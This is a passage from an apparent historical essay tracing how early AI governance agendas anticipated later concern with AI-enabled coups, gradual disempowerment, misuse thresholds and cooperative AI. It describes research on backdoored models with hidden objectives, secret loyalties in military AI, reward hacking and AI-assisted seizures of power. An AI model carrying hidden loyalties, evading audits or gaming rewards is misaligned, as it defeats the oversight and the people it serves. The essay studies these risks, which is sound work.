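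Readers in 2025 can also pick out the sentences that match current concerns. The sentence on officers' consent now looks prescient, but the same paragraph mentions lie detection, which Dafoe had put first on his list of tools for totalitarian rule. Davidson and colleagues did not include lie detection among the main abilities that would help someone stage a coup. If they had, historians might now credit Dafoe with anticipating that instead.

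The broadest matches are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because Dafoe named only four sources of catastrophic risk. Robust totalitarianism closely resembles the AI-enabled coup, and value erosion closely resembles gradual disempowerment, both concerns that became prominent from 2025. The other two sources, great-power war and misaligned AI, were prominent all along.

Dafoe's point about soldiers also matches today's concern too closely to be a coincidence. He identified who restrains a leader, how they do it, and which technology would make them unnecessary. Many people who feared autonomous weapons in 2018 worried about civilian deaths or accidental wars, so his point about soldiers' consent was far from inevitable.

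The resemblance is weakest in how much priority each gave the problem. Davidson and colleagues devoted a whole report to coups, while Dafoe did not follow up his sentence on consent and reserved his strongest language for international security. Dafoe also thought domestic politics generally mattered less if AGI came within ten years, whereas Davidson and colleagues considered AI that might arrive within five or ten years and urged governments to start preparing immediately because safeguards would take time to build.

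This disagreement has practical consequences. In 2018, a foundation that expected short timelines and had money for one project would have learned from Dafoe's agenda to fund research on races between states. Dafoe declined to rank his questions, so he did not advise against studying who can give orders to a company's AI or how an army could test robots for hidden loyalties, but he gave readers little reason to choose those projects.

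### Did the later writers use the agendas?

There is little direct evidence that this earlier work influenced today's concern with power concentration, despite the resemblance. The long reference list of *AI-Enabled Coups* omits Dafoe's agenda, the Malicious Use report, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. It also omits Allen and Chan, although Davidson and colleagues used the same comparison with the resource curse. They cited a political scientist's review of the curse and Luke Drago's 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse*. They did cite Bostrom's paper on openness, which was part of the Oxford work of those years.

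The personal connections are much stronger. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, is among those Dafoe especially thanked in his 2018 agenda. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Helen Toner appear in the acknowledgements of both documents. The 2025 report's acknowledgements also include Haydn Belfield, who had co-written the Malicious Use report with Toner and others. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while working at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had supported the Oxford group.

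Shulman's work is the longest-running link between the early research and today's concern with power concentration. He co-wrote the 2013 model of AI races and contributed ideas to Dafoe's agenda. In 2023 he, Finnveden and a third researcher published *AGI and Lock-in*, which argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues relied on that paper when they warned that the leaders of a coup might never lose power.

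These links make it likely that ideas passed between the two groups in conversation, but they don't show which ideas or in which direction. Shulman may have given Dafoe and Davidson each the same idea separately. Hadshar presumably knew the agenda, but she may have learned nothing about coups from it, since it contains so little on them.

The missing citations also have an innocent explanation. Dafoe gave no source for his statement that officers had restrained leaders in the past, so research on coups and dictatorships offers better support for that claim. Davidson and colleagues drew on such research, citing Milan Svolik's work on authoritarian rule and Naunihal Singh's study of why military coups succeed, and they thanked several political scientists for comments. Dafoe had urged researchers to learn from political science, and they did, whether or not they had his advice in mind.

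*Gradual Disempowerment* came from a different line of work. Kulveit and colleagues presented their argument as a generalisation of earlier research on how AI affects separate parts of society, including work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Dafoe had also cited Korinek and Stiglitz on AI and inequality, so the two texts may resemble each other on labour because both drew on the same economics.

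David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI was structural. He is a plausible link to the debate that Zwetsloot and Dafoe helped start, but his objections to their categories suggest that he formed his view of incentives largely independently.

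## Which of these concerns did later research take up?

Later researchers took up misuse more thoroughly than any other concern in the 2017–2019 agendas. Conflict between AI systems became a small technical field with its own foundation. Serious technical work on the risk of people using AI to seize power began only around 2025. GovAI is the natural place to look first for this later research, because Dafoe led it until 2021 and its staff knew his agenda well.

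### What GovAI studied

GovAI's annual report for 2018 summarised ten works. Several, including the agenda and the Malicious Use report, touched on power inside countries, but none had it as the main subject. Over the next three years, GovAI's researchers approached the subject mostly by asking who would control the technology. Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, which GovAI listed for 2019, compared how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each one matured. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe examined how national security had affected American antitrust decisions, and Nathan Calvin and Leung studied what companies do with their AI patents and other intellectual property. In 2021 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and colleagues reviewed the legal powers the American government could use to steer AI, work that Dafoe had asked researchers to do.

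These studies help a government that wants to restrain a company, and they would also help one that wants to take it over. They are less useful to anyone worried about what that government might do to its citizens after a takeover.

Surveillance got more direct attention. Andrew Trask of DeepMind wrote a paper with Garfinkel, Dafoe and others on "structured transparency", which means getting a useful answer from sensitive data without exposing the data to misuse. For instance, a health agency might learn that two phones had been close together without collecting a record of everyone's movements. GovAI listed the paper among its work for 2020, when Garfinkel, Dafoe and Toby Shevlane also argued for such designs in contact-tracing apps. Trask and colleagues divided the problem into five parts. Four concern the privacy and accuracy of a system's inputs and outputs. The fifth, "flow governance",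 concerns who can change the rules. It matters most for power, because a ministry that can change the rules alone can remove the other protections.

The boldest work on domestic power was a 2021 essay by Garfinkel, who had just succeeded Dafoe as head of GovAI, on whether democracy would last. He observed that nearly all states had been dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy had become common only in the last two hundred. He drew on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from revolt. Industrialization reduced the threat from voters, because a car factory is harder to seize and divide than an estate, and its owner gains from having educated workers. It also made revolt more dangerous to elites, because those workers can strike, gather in cities and refuse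 to be conscripted.

Widespread automation would undo these changes. Elites would have less to fear from strikes and revolts. Elections would also become more threatening to them, because most voters would live on welfare payments and might demand a much larger share of the wealth. Garfinkel said that if he had to bet, he would bet against democracy on a timescale of centuries, but he warned that such theories are hard to confirm.

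Garfinkel made much of the economic argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* four years earlier. He also answered the question that Dafoe had passed over when he treated displaced workers chiefly as voters with demands. Garfinkel thanked Dafoe for conversations about AI's political effects, so people at GovAI were discussing the idea. But GovAI listed the piece with blog posts and talks, and the idea did not become a research programme there.

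The table shows how the centre's main publications changed between 2021 and 2025. It puts each item in the two annual lists under one theme, based on the item's title and summary, and leaves out essays, opinion articles and the 2021 list of affiliates' work.

| Main theme | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, war and bargaining between states | 8 | 0 |
| Company practices, policy and regulation | 6 | 9 |
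| Jobs, growth and sharing wealth | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperation between AI systems, and AI agents | 2 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 0 | 3 |
| Surveys of opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Other technical subjects and general assessments | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure or abuse of power within a country | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **28** |

Neither list covered domestic power. The earlier list covered international rivalry, which Dafoe had called potentially the most important subject, but the later one did not. GovAI had not dropped the subject entirely, since GovAI (2026) also reported a roundtable on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. Still, its publications had moved from political science towards advice for companies and regulators.

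Counting titles misses papers that discuss power as part of another subject. In its annual report for 2024, GovAI (2025) described a large study of computing power as a tool of governance. Girish Sastry and his co-authors thought that governments could use computing hardware to oversee AI because it is detectable and comes from a very concentrated supply chain, but they warned that badly designed controls could centralise power. Alan Chan and colleagues raised a similar worry about schemes for tracking AI agents. In both cases, the concentration of power appears as a possible side effect of governing AI, which is a different subject from a chief executive or president who wants power.

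GovAI's work on jobs, like Dafoe's, does not measure whether workers could still win anything by going on strike. Its researchers estimated that language models could directly affect 17 per cent of the average American company's work tasks, and 47 per cent if companies partly integrated the models into their other software. In a randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by between 34 and 140 per cent on most of the legal tasks tested. These numbers help predict which workers will have to adapt.

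Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) took up the concern about power in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They argued that a state could use AGI to watch and control people until the state became a "despotic Leviathan", or that private groups with AGI might become so capable that the state lost its legitimacy, leaving an "absent Leviathan". Dafoe had described the first danger with the same image in 2018. The second is closer to his account of superstar firms, in which the government stayed in charge.

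In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) returned to Garfinkel's subject and argued that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last. He worked at Forethought, as did Tom Davidson, who was lead author on *AI-Enabled Coups*. GovAI planned to start work in 2026 on how states use AI, including for military purposes. That could bring it back to Dafoe's question about soldiers, though most of the specific threats it listed for that year were attacks by outsiders, such as cybercrime, chemical attacks and sabotage of the electrical grid.

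### Misuse, from GPT-2 to safety frameworks

The Malicious Use report had suggested that researchers should sometimes withhold dangerous results, and OpenAI soon tried this with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a version less than a tenth as large as the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. GovAI listed seven people as having written the announcement, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had also co-written the Malicious Use report.

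By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. This could mean that delaying the full release had prevented misuse, or that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The staged release mattered more as a precedent, because it showed that a laboratory could treat publication as a security decision.

Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether withholding AI research was sensible. Computer security specialists usually favour disclosing software flaws because the owner can then repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this conclusion does not automatically apply to AI. If a researcher publishes a better way to generate convincing lies, for example, a software update cannot make people harder to fool.

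Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the balance between attack and defence more formally. They found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, suppose an attacker and a defender both search a program with 100 flaws, and each has the same probability of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. It can expect to have nine usable flaws if each side finds 10 per cent of them, 25 if each finds half, nine again if each finds 90 per cent, and about one if each finds 99 per cent. AI that makes both sides better at searching could therefore be dangerous for some years and then make software safer, provided the defender keeps searching as hard as the attacker.

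OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but in 2020 it kept the successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and let customers send requests to it. Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access", and it closely resembled the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues had discussed.

In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell showed how imprecise a provider's filters still were, using the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They called the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", since a restriction may prevent more good uses than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gets 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest will stop 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Blocking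 that many harmless requests would not be worthwhile to prevent jokes about politicians, but it would be well worthwhile to prevent someone from getting instructions on making a toxin. Anderljung and Hazell therefore thought restrictions on capabilities were justified when the possible harm was large, other measures were insufficient, and the restriction could be well targeted.

Anderljung and Hazell also suggested checking customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. This works less well against powerful customers, because a ministry of the interior will pass most identity checks. For repressive governments, they mentioned export controls and human rights assessments by cloud companies. These measures might stop a foreign regime from renting computers, but they do little about the company's own government.

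A developer has to know whether its model has dangerous abilities before it can restrict them. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Shevlane, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test for such abilities before training, during training and before release. They called for tests of both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities included hacking, acquiring weapons, helping to develop AI, persuasion and "political strategy", meaning the social understanding and planning needed to gain and use political influence.

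The list included political strategy, which gave technical researchers a possible starting point for work on seizures of power. Companies mostly built on other items. In their safety frameworks, they set capability thresholds and promised stronger precautions if a model crossed one. Many leading developers published frameworks under commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The standard misuse thresholds came to cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, usually alongside a threshold for automating AI research.

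Company frameworks covered persuasion less consistently. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework in December 2023, then removed it in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies should assess manipulation. By the end of 2025, none of the three companies with the best-known frameworks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) had set a threshold for how much an AI system could help someone seize a government.

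The work behind the biological thresholds is far more developed. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how the risk of an attack would change if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan its use. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. Righetti estimated that this would result in 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing that figure by the 0.85-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind.

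Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his estimate and reached similar medians, but all were very uncertain. In a separate study, experts and forecasters had expected certain biological capabilities only after 2030, but GovAI reported that language models had already reached them. The numbers may be far off, but someone who disagrees can identify the assumption at fault and change it. Davidson and colleagues offered no comparable estimate for coups.

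Researchers also worked out how a company might prove that a model is safe to release. GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence, for a model that lacks the skill to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, tests the model on tasks that represent those uses, and argues that its failures show it can't add much risk. If the model succeeds at the tasks, this argument no longer works, and the developer must show that its safeguards would stop an attacker, which is much harder.

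The frameworks also reflected race dynamics. Some companies reserved the right to relax their precautions if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without those precautions. In 2025, Sophie Williams and colleagues at GovAI identified problems with this practice. It is appealing because one company's caution achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

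In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change GovAI called the policy's most significant update yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model behaves almost exactly this way, because it can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

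### Cooperation between AI systems

Dafoe pursued his interest in conflict through technical research. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), he and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, asked AI researchers to treat cooperation as a problem in its own right. They considered situations ranging from two cars meeting on a motorway to arms control, and divided the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions.

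Two AI systems negotiating over a fishing ground for their governments would each need to work out how much fish the other side really needs, convey their own side's needs credibly, and be able to promise not to overfish. They would also need an inspector or court to deal with cheating. A system that is excellent at pursuing its own government's goals may still lack all of this, which is why Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment alone would not be enough.

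Research on cooperative intelligence grew quickly for an academic field. Dafoe and colleagues helped organise a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Its speakers included James Fearon, whose theory of war Clifton had used in his 2019 agenda. GovAI credited the paper by Dafoe and his co-authors with leading to a $15 million foundation for research on cooperative intelligence. No other question from the Oxford agendas led so directly to a funded technical field.

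Clifton and Dafoe then worked together on a difficulty that the simple bargaining models leave out. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues, including both of them, considered AI systems that all want to cooperate but disagree about what is fair. For example, two systems might have to divide £100. One has learned to split everything equally, while the other has learned to give more to whoever contributed more. Each regards the other's proposal as cheating and refuses it, so both get nothing. Each would have cooperated with a copy of itself, so testing a system only against its copies would not reveal the problem.

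By 2025 the research had broadened. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond, Chan, Clifton and more than forty others, sorts the ways that groups of AI systems can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information and the inability to make binding promises, which are the two causes of war in Clifton's examples. Collusion is an important addition because cooperation between AI systems can itself do harm, as when two pricing programs learn to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

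Chan and colleagues at GovAI worked on rules and tools for AI agents, which act for people with little supervision. They proposed an "agent infrastructure" outside the agents, like the protocols that make it safe to enter a card number on a website. For instance, it would link an agent to the person responsible for it, so that someone the agent had defrauded would know whom to sue. Alignment can't do this, because an agent that obeys a fraudster is still aligned with him.

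A government could use the same connection to identify a citizen who had sent an agent to find other critics of the police. Chan and colleagues had acknowledged this kind of problem in earlier work, where they discussed how tracking agents affects privacy and the concentration of power. Otherwise, research in this field took up the agendas' concern with conflict between AI systems and largely left aside the question of whom those systems serve.

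### Hidden loyalties and illegitimate orders

Technical researchers had studied a large part of the coup problem before anyone called it that, because a secret loyalty is a kind of hidden aim and they were already learning to look for hidden aims in general. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave under certain conditions and found that standard safety training could fail to remove the behaviour. The team was worried about deceptive AI, but the result applies equally to a loyalty that someone has deliberately built into a model.

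In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an undesirable aim and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model as a customer would, and did not identify it.

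The experiment gives some encouragement about what auditors can do, though it tested only one model, and the model's makers wanted the teams to have a fair chance. It is also relevant to Davidson and colleagues' fear that a company might withhold training data from its auditors. An executive who had hidden a loyalty would presumably offer auditors the same kind of access that the fourth team had when it failed. So the value of the technique depends heavily on whether somebody can compel a company to open its records. GovAI's recent work on "embedded assessments", which would let assessors examine a developer's internal systems and practices, addresses that part of the problem.

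An auditor would also have to be very thorough. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a minority of the armed forces can carry out a coup, because its leaders only have to convince everyone else that they have already won. He cited Naunihal Singh's study of coups, in which plotters seize radio stations and announce their victory, and opponents stay quiet because they cannot tell how many others feel the same way. Davidson thought secret loyalty in 10 per cent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

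Suppose a tenth of the systems in a large and varied force are disloyal, and an auditor examines 20 systems at random. Even with a perfect test, the chance of finding no disloyal system is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 per cent. If the test detects a hidden loyalty only half the time, that chance rises to 36 per cent. When many machines run the same model, one thorough audit could cover all of them, but one undetected loyalty would also affect all of them. Having several suppliers reduces that danger but gives the auditor more models to check.

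A ruler could get an obedient AI system through a hidden loyalty, but he could also openly give illegal orders to a system trained to follow his instructions. AI companies began to address this second risk in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The clearest example is the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models.

Anthropic's short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to make biological weapons and helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The reason for the rule on seizing control is the familiar concern that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a usurper needs. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule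 applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic also gave Claude questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate. The questions are whether someone is gaining power by methods widely accepted as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. They would work fairly well for identifying a staged emergency or a secret loyalty. They are less useful against a company that grows lawfully and publicly until nobody can restrain it, since it may use fair methods and act openly while courts and the press slowly lose the ability to check it.

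Dafoe described the need for officers' consent as a human check that AI might remove. Anthropic was trying to train a replacement for that check into its AI, which is the strongest evidence that technical work absorbed some of the early concern with power. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in 2025, when it added principles to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The principles oppose using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

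Such rules have limits. A model can refuse only what it recognises, and a plotter can divide a plan into tasks that each look innocent. Anthropic also states that its constitution covers its general-purpose models, and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Military systems, where a refusal would matter most, could well be among those specialised models. A company can also delete its own rules. The clause about requests from Anthropic itself would restrain an executive who tried to misuse an existing model, but not one who could quietly have the next model trained on a different document.

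### Counting papers and asking researchers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to safe AI development and sorted them into nine approaches. Work on interpretability and on improving AI through human feedback was common. The safety of interacting AI systems was one of three areas with few or no papers, and they did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study it.

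This supports the view that cooperative AI, despite having its own foundation and roots at DeepMind, remained marginal in company safety research. It can't show much about power concentration, because Delaney and colleagues defined safe development as building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They would therefore have excluded papers on monopoly or the political effects of automation, however many the companies had written. In 2024, researchers were still using the division between misuse and accidents, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised in 2019, to decide what to count.

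Counts like this have other limits. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that companies have good reason to keep some work on misuse secret, because publishing a defence also informs attackers. A paper on hidden objectives would count as alignment research even if it later helped auditors catch a would-be dictator. Anthropic's constitution isn't counted because it is not a research paper, yet it may affect what AI does in a crisis more than dozens of papers would. A study that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year.

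A 2021 survey avoids some of these problems by asking researchers what they feared instead of relying on what they published. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett approached 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. One was a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, a scenario Bostrom had made famous. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the others were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

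Respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Many took misuse and war seriously when asked, which suggests that the field did not simply regard them as unimportant. A researcher may also consider one danger likely but work on another that suits her training.

But the survey, like the paper counts, can only detect concerns that its categories distinguish. Someone worried about a president using a robot army to seize power had to classify that fear as misuse, along with a terrorist's engineered virus. Someone who expected people to lose their influence gradually had to choose Christiano's slow scenario, which is caused by a failure of alignment, or leave the fear outside the named scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett could therefore measure how much their colleagues worried about misuse, but not how many of them had a coup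 in mind.

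## Why did technical safety research take up so little on power?

Technical safety researchers worked on deliberate misuse of AI for years before they did much about people using AI to seize or keep power. Any explanation for their neglect of power has to account for this difference. If they had left all social questions to political scientists, for instance, they would have neglected misuse too.

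The table lists what six possible explanations predict. In fact, misuse got a good deal of attention, while power concentration got little until about 2025.

| Explanation | Prediction for misuse | Prediction for power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Governance researchers were responsible for it | Neglect | Neglect |
| It did not suggest experiments | Attention wherever someone can design a test | Neglect |
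| Governance writers did not ask technical researchers to study it | Attention, since the Malicious Use report addressed them | Neglect |
| Alignment had to come first | Delay | Delay |
| AI companies employed many of the researchers | Attention, since companies also want to stop criminals | Neglect, especially of seizures by companies |
| AI was not yet capable enough | Attention as AI improves | Attention later, since a coup needs better AI |

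Neither division of labour nor the priority of alignment accounts for how technical safety research treated misuse, so neither can be the whole explanation. The other four explanations fit its treatment of both power and misuse, so choosing between them takes other evidence. First-hand testimony is scarce, because researchers often explain why they chose a subject but seldom why they left another one alone. Several explanations may also be true at once.

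### "Exclusive (and exhaustive)"

In a footnote to his agenda, Dafoe wrote that AI safety and AI governance could serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work needed to build beneficial AI. A technical researcher who accepted this division could reasonably leave coups, monopolies and surveillance states to governance researchers.

Three pages later, however, Dafoe listed reducing misuse among the goals of AI safety. One of his examples was a self-driving car that stays safe even if terrorists try to hack many cars at once. He gave technical researchers no similar task for preventing robust totalitarianism. A division of labour that gave technical researchers misuse but not power would fit what happened, but it would not explain why people drew the line there.

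Dafoe also left at least one technical problem to governance research. He asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that people without technical training could judge its goals and outsiders could verify them while learning fewer of its developer's secrets. A parliament could use such a method to check whose orders an army's robots obey without finding out how they aim. Political scientists can explain why a parliament would want this method, but engineers would have to build it.

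The line also appeared two years before the footnote, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but focused on accidents. It ended with a list of related problems that other people were studying, including "abuse" (the use of machine learning to attack or harm people) and "policy" (responses to the economic and social consequences of machine learning).

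Dafoe cited the paper by Amodei and colleagues when he introduced AI safety, so in his footnote he was probably describing a division that already existed. Technical researchers later took up much of what Amodei and colleagues had called abuse, so they were evidently willing to work across that division on some subjects, but they left most of the policy questions alone.

### Problems that come with an experiment

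Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They illustrated five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although nobody has time to check every decision.
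- **Safe exploration:** it may try out new ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

They also suggested experiments. To study distributional shift, a researcher could train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings, then test it on noisy or accented speech and measure whether it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A graduate student could start on this within a week and would know at the end whether the method had worked.

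The politics part of Dafoe's agenda, by contrast, asked whether surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian systems more capable and resilient, and how countries would respond to large increases in inequality. No one can score answers to these questions on a test set. Dafoe told researchers that a question is more tractable if they have a well-defined strategy for it, can study it in isolation or can reduce it to matters of fact. A computer scientist who followed this advice would probably have chosen to work on the speech recogniser rather than on the political questions.

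Amodei and colleagues did consider one kind of power, an AI system's influence over its surroundings. They discussed penalising a robot for "empowerment", a measure of how much information its possible actions carry about what happens next. A robot locked in a small room would score higher if it had the key. But the measure captures precision better than impact. A robot with a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes can either press it or not, so it scores only one bit, while a robot that can reliably put a vase in any of 1,024 places scores ten bits.

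If researchers could not yet measure a robot's influence over a building, they were unlikely to be able to measure a president's influence over a country. If influence were measured in bits, a general whose only decision is whether to order an attack would score one bit.

Another reason Amodei and colleagues' scheme leaves out power is that it classifies accidents by where the design process went wrong, such as in the choice of objective or the training data. When a ruler orders a surveillance system and engineers deliver exactly what he asked for, nothing has gone wrong in the design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address.

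The form of the problems explains a lot, including why research on biological misuse advanced so quickly once people could ask a language model about pathogens. But people have to write the tests, so the lack of tests for power is partly a result of the neglect it is supposed to explain. Shevlane, Dafoe and colleagues included political strategy in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and hacking, and companies could have paid specialists on coups to write tests for it, as they did with biologists.

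### Whom the authors asked for help

Dafoe named the expertise he wanted for each part of his agenda. For the technical landscape, he wanted people who knew AI, economic modelling, forecasting and the history of technology, among other subjects. For AI politics, which contains most of his questions about power, he wanted specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security. They would use methods such as case studies, statistics and close contact with the people they studied. A machine-learning researcher could easily have concluded that Dafoe did not need her for the politics research.

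Dafoe also took his concerns directly to technical researchers. In slides for a machine-learning conference, he listed surveillance and control, AI oligopolies and mass labour displacement among the extreme challenges that even near-term AI might bring. He then suggested five things AI researchers could do, crediting Brundage for the list: help to map the technical landscape, improve public understanding of AI, build an international network for science diplomacy, consider the social impact of their work, and "focus on technical problems especially pertinent to social problems".

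Only the last of these asks for technical research on a social problem, and the slide does not name one. A listener worried about autonomous weapons that fire on protesters would still have had to work out what to build or test. The Malicious Use report gave technical readers much more to do, including attacking their own systems to find weaknesses and delaying the publication of dangerous results.

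Leading technical researchers probably knew about Dafoe's concerns. In the agenda, he thanked Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving, and two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and Olah. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain why this group did so little work on power, though it may explain why researchers further from Oxford did none.

Technical writers also had to consider their readers. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author later said that he and three colleagues had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Andrew Critch, who studied AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, described the same caution in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that *Concrete Problems in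 AI Safety* "reads perfectly" as a paper about tipping over vases if the reader pretends to find existential risk ridiculous.

Critch added that people worried about human extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He had often heard them say that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety. He thought the word "safety" suggested acute harm to everyone else, meaning harm that happens at a particular time and place. Gradual loss of influence fits neither meaning well, since it need not kill anyone and does not happen at a particular moment.

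Writers who avoided discussing extinction to seem respectable would presumably also have avoided discussing a chief executive with a private army of drones. But the wish to seem respectable does not explain why they avoided surveillance, since many academics already took it seriously and AI Now easily found readers for its reports on the police.

### Alignment first

Some researchers thought questions about who controls AI should wait until people knew how to control it. Christiano set out what he called a standard argument for alignment in a reply to Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He thought AI systems might plausibly end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. If developers could better control what their systems were trying to do, the systems would be more likely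 to do what the developers wanted, which would reduce the danger.

Rob Bensinger applied similar reasoning to dictators in a comment under Krueger's 2023 post. If a would-be dictator fails to align his AI, Bensinger would class the result as an accident, because the dictator's intentions make no difference to a system he can't control. If researchers did solve alignment, Bensinger considered the risk of global totalitarianism small but not negligible. He thought it more likely that developers without enough moral humility would damage humanity's long-term potential in less extreme ways.

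Other commenters treated the fear of bad actors as a beginner's mistake. Steven Byrnes complained that newcomers assumed he was worried about someone deliberately using AI to kill everybody, even after he had insisted 25 times that he meant an AI doing so against its operators' wishes. People who spend their time correcting this misunderstanding have a reason not to talk much about bad actors.

These comments are the most direct evidence for any of the six explanations, because the commenters gave reasons for putting human villains second. But they are a few forum remarks, made several years after the agendas. The 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found that many researchers took misuse seriously when asked.

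An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose alignment has a 50 per cent chance of failing catastrophically, and if it succeeds, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone uses aligned AI to seize power. The risk from misalignment is then 50 per cent and the risk of a seizure is 5 per cent, so alignment deserves far more attention. If those two chances are instead 10 per cent and 30 per cent, the risk from misalignment is 10 per cent and the risk of a seizure is 27 per cent.

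The case for putting alignment first therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and it weakens as alignment research succeeds. Someone who accepts this case should want work on power to begin well before alignment is solved, because writing laws and testing weapons for hidden loyalties take time.

The argument also treats control as all or nothing. Someone plotting a coup only needs weapons that obey him for the week of the coup, even if they later turn out to have serious faults. Police can track dissidents by face recognition without solving alignment at all. The argument therefore explains why people neglected a dictator's use of superintelligence much better than it explains why they neglected the kinds of repression that Dafoe expected from ordinary AI.

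### Two dissenters

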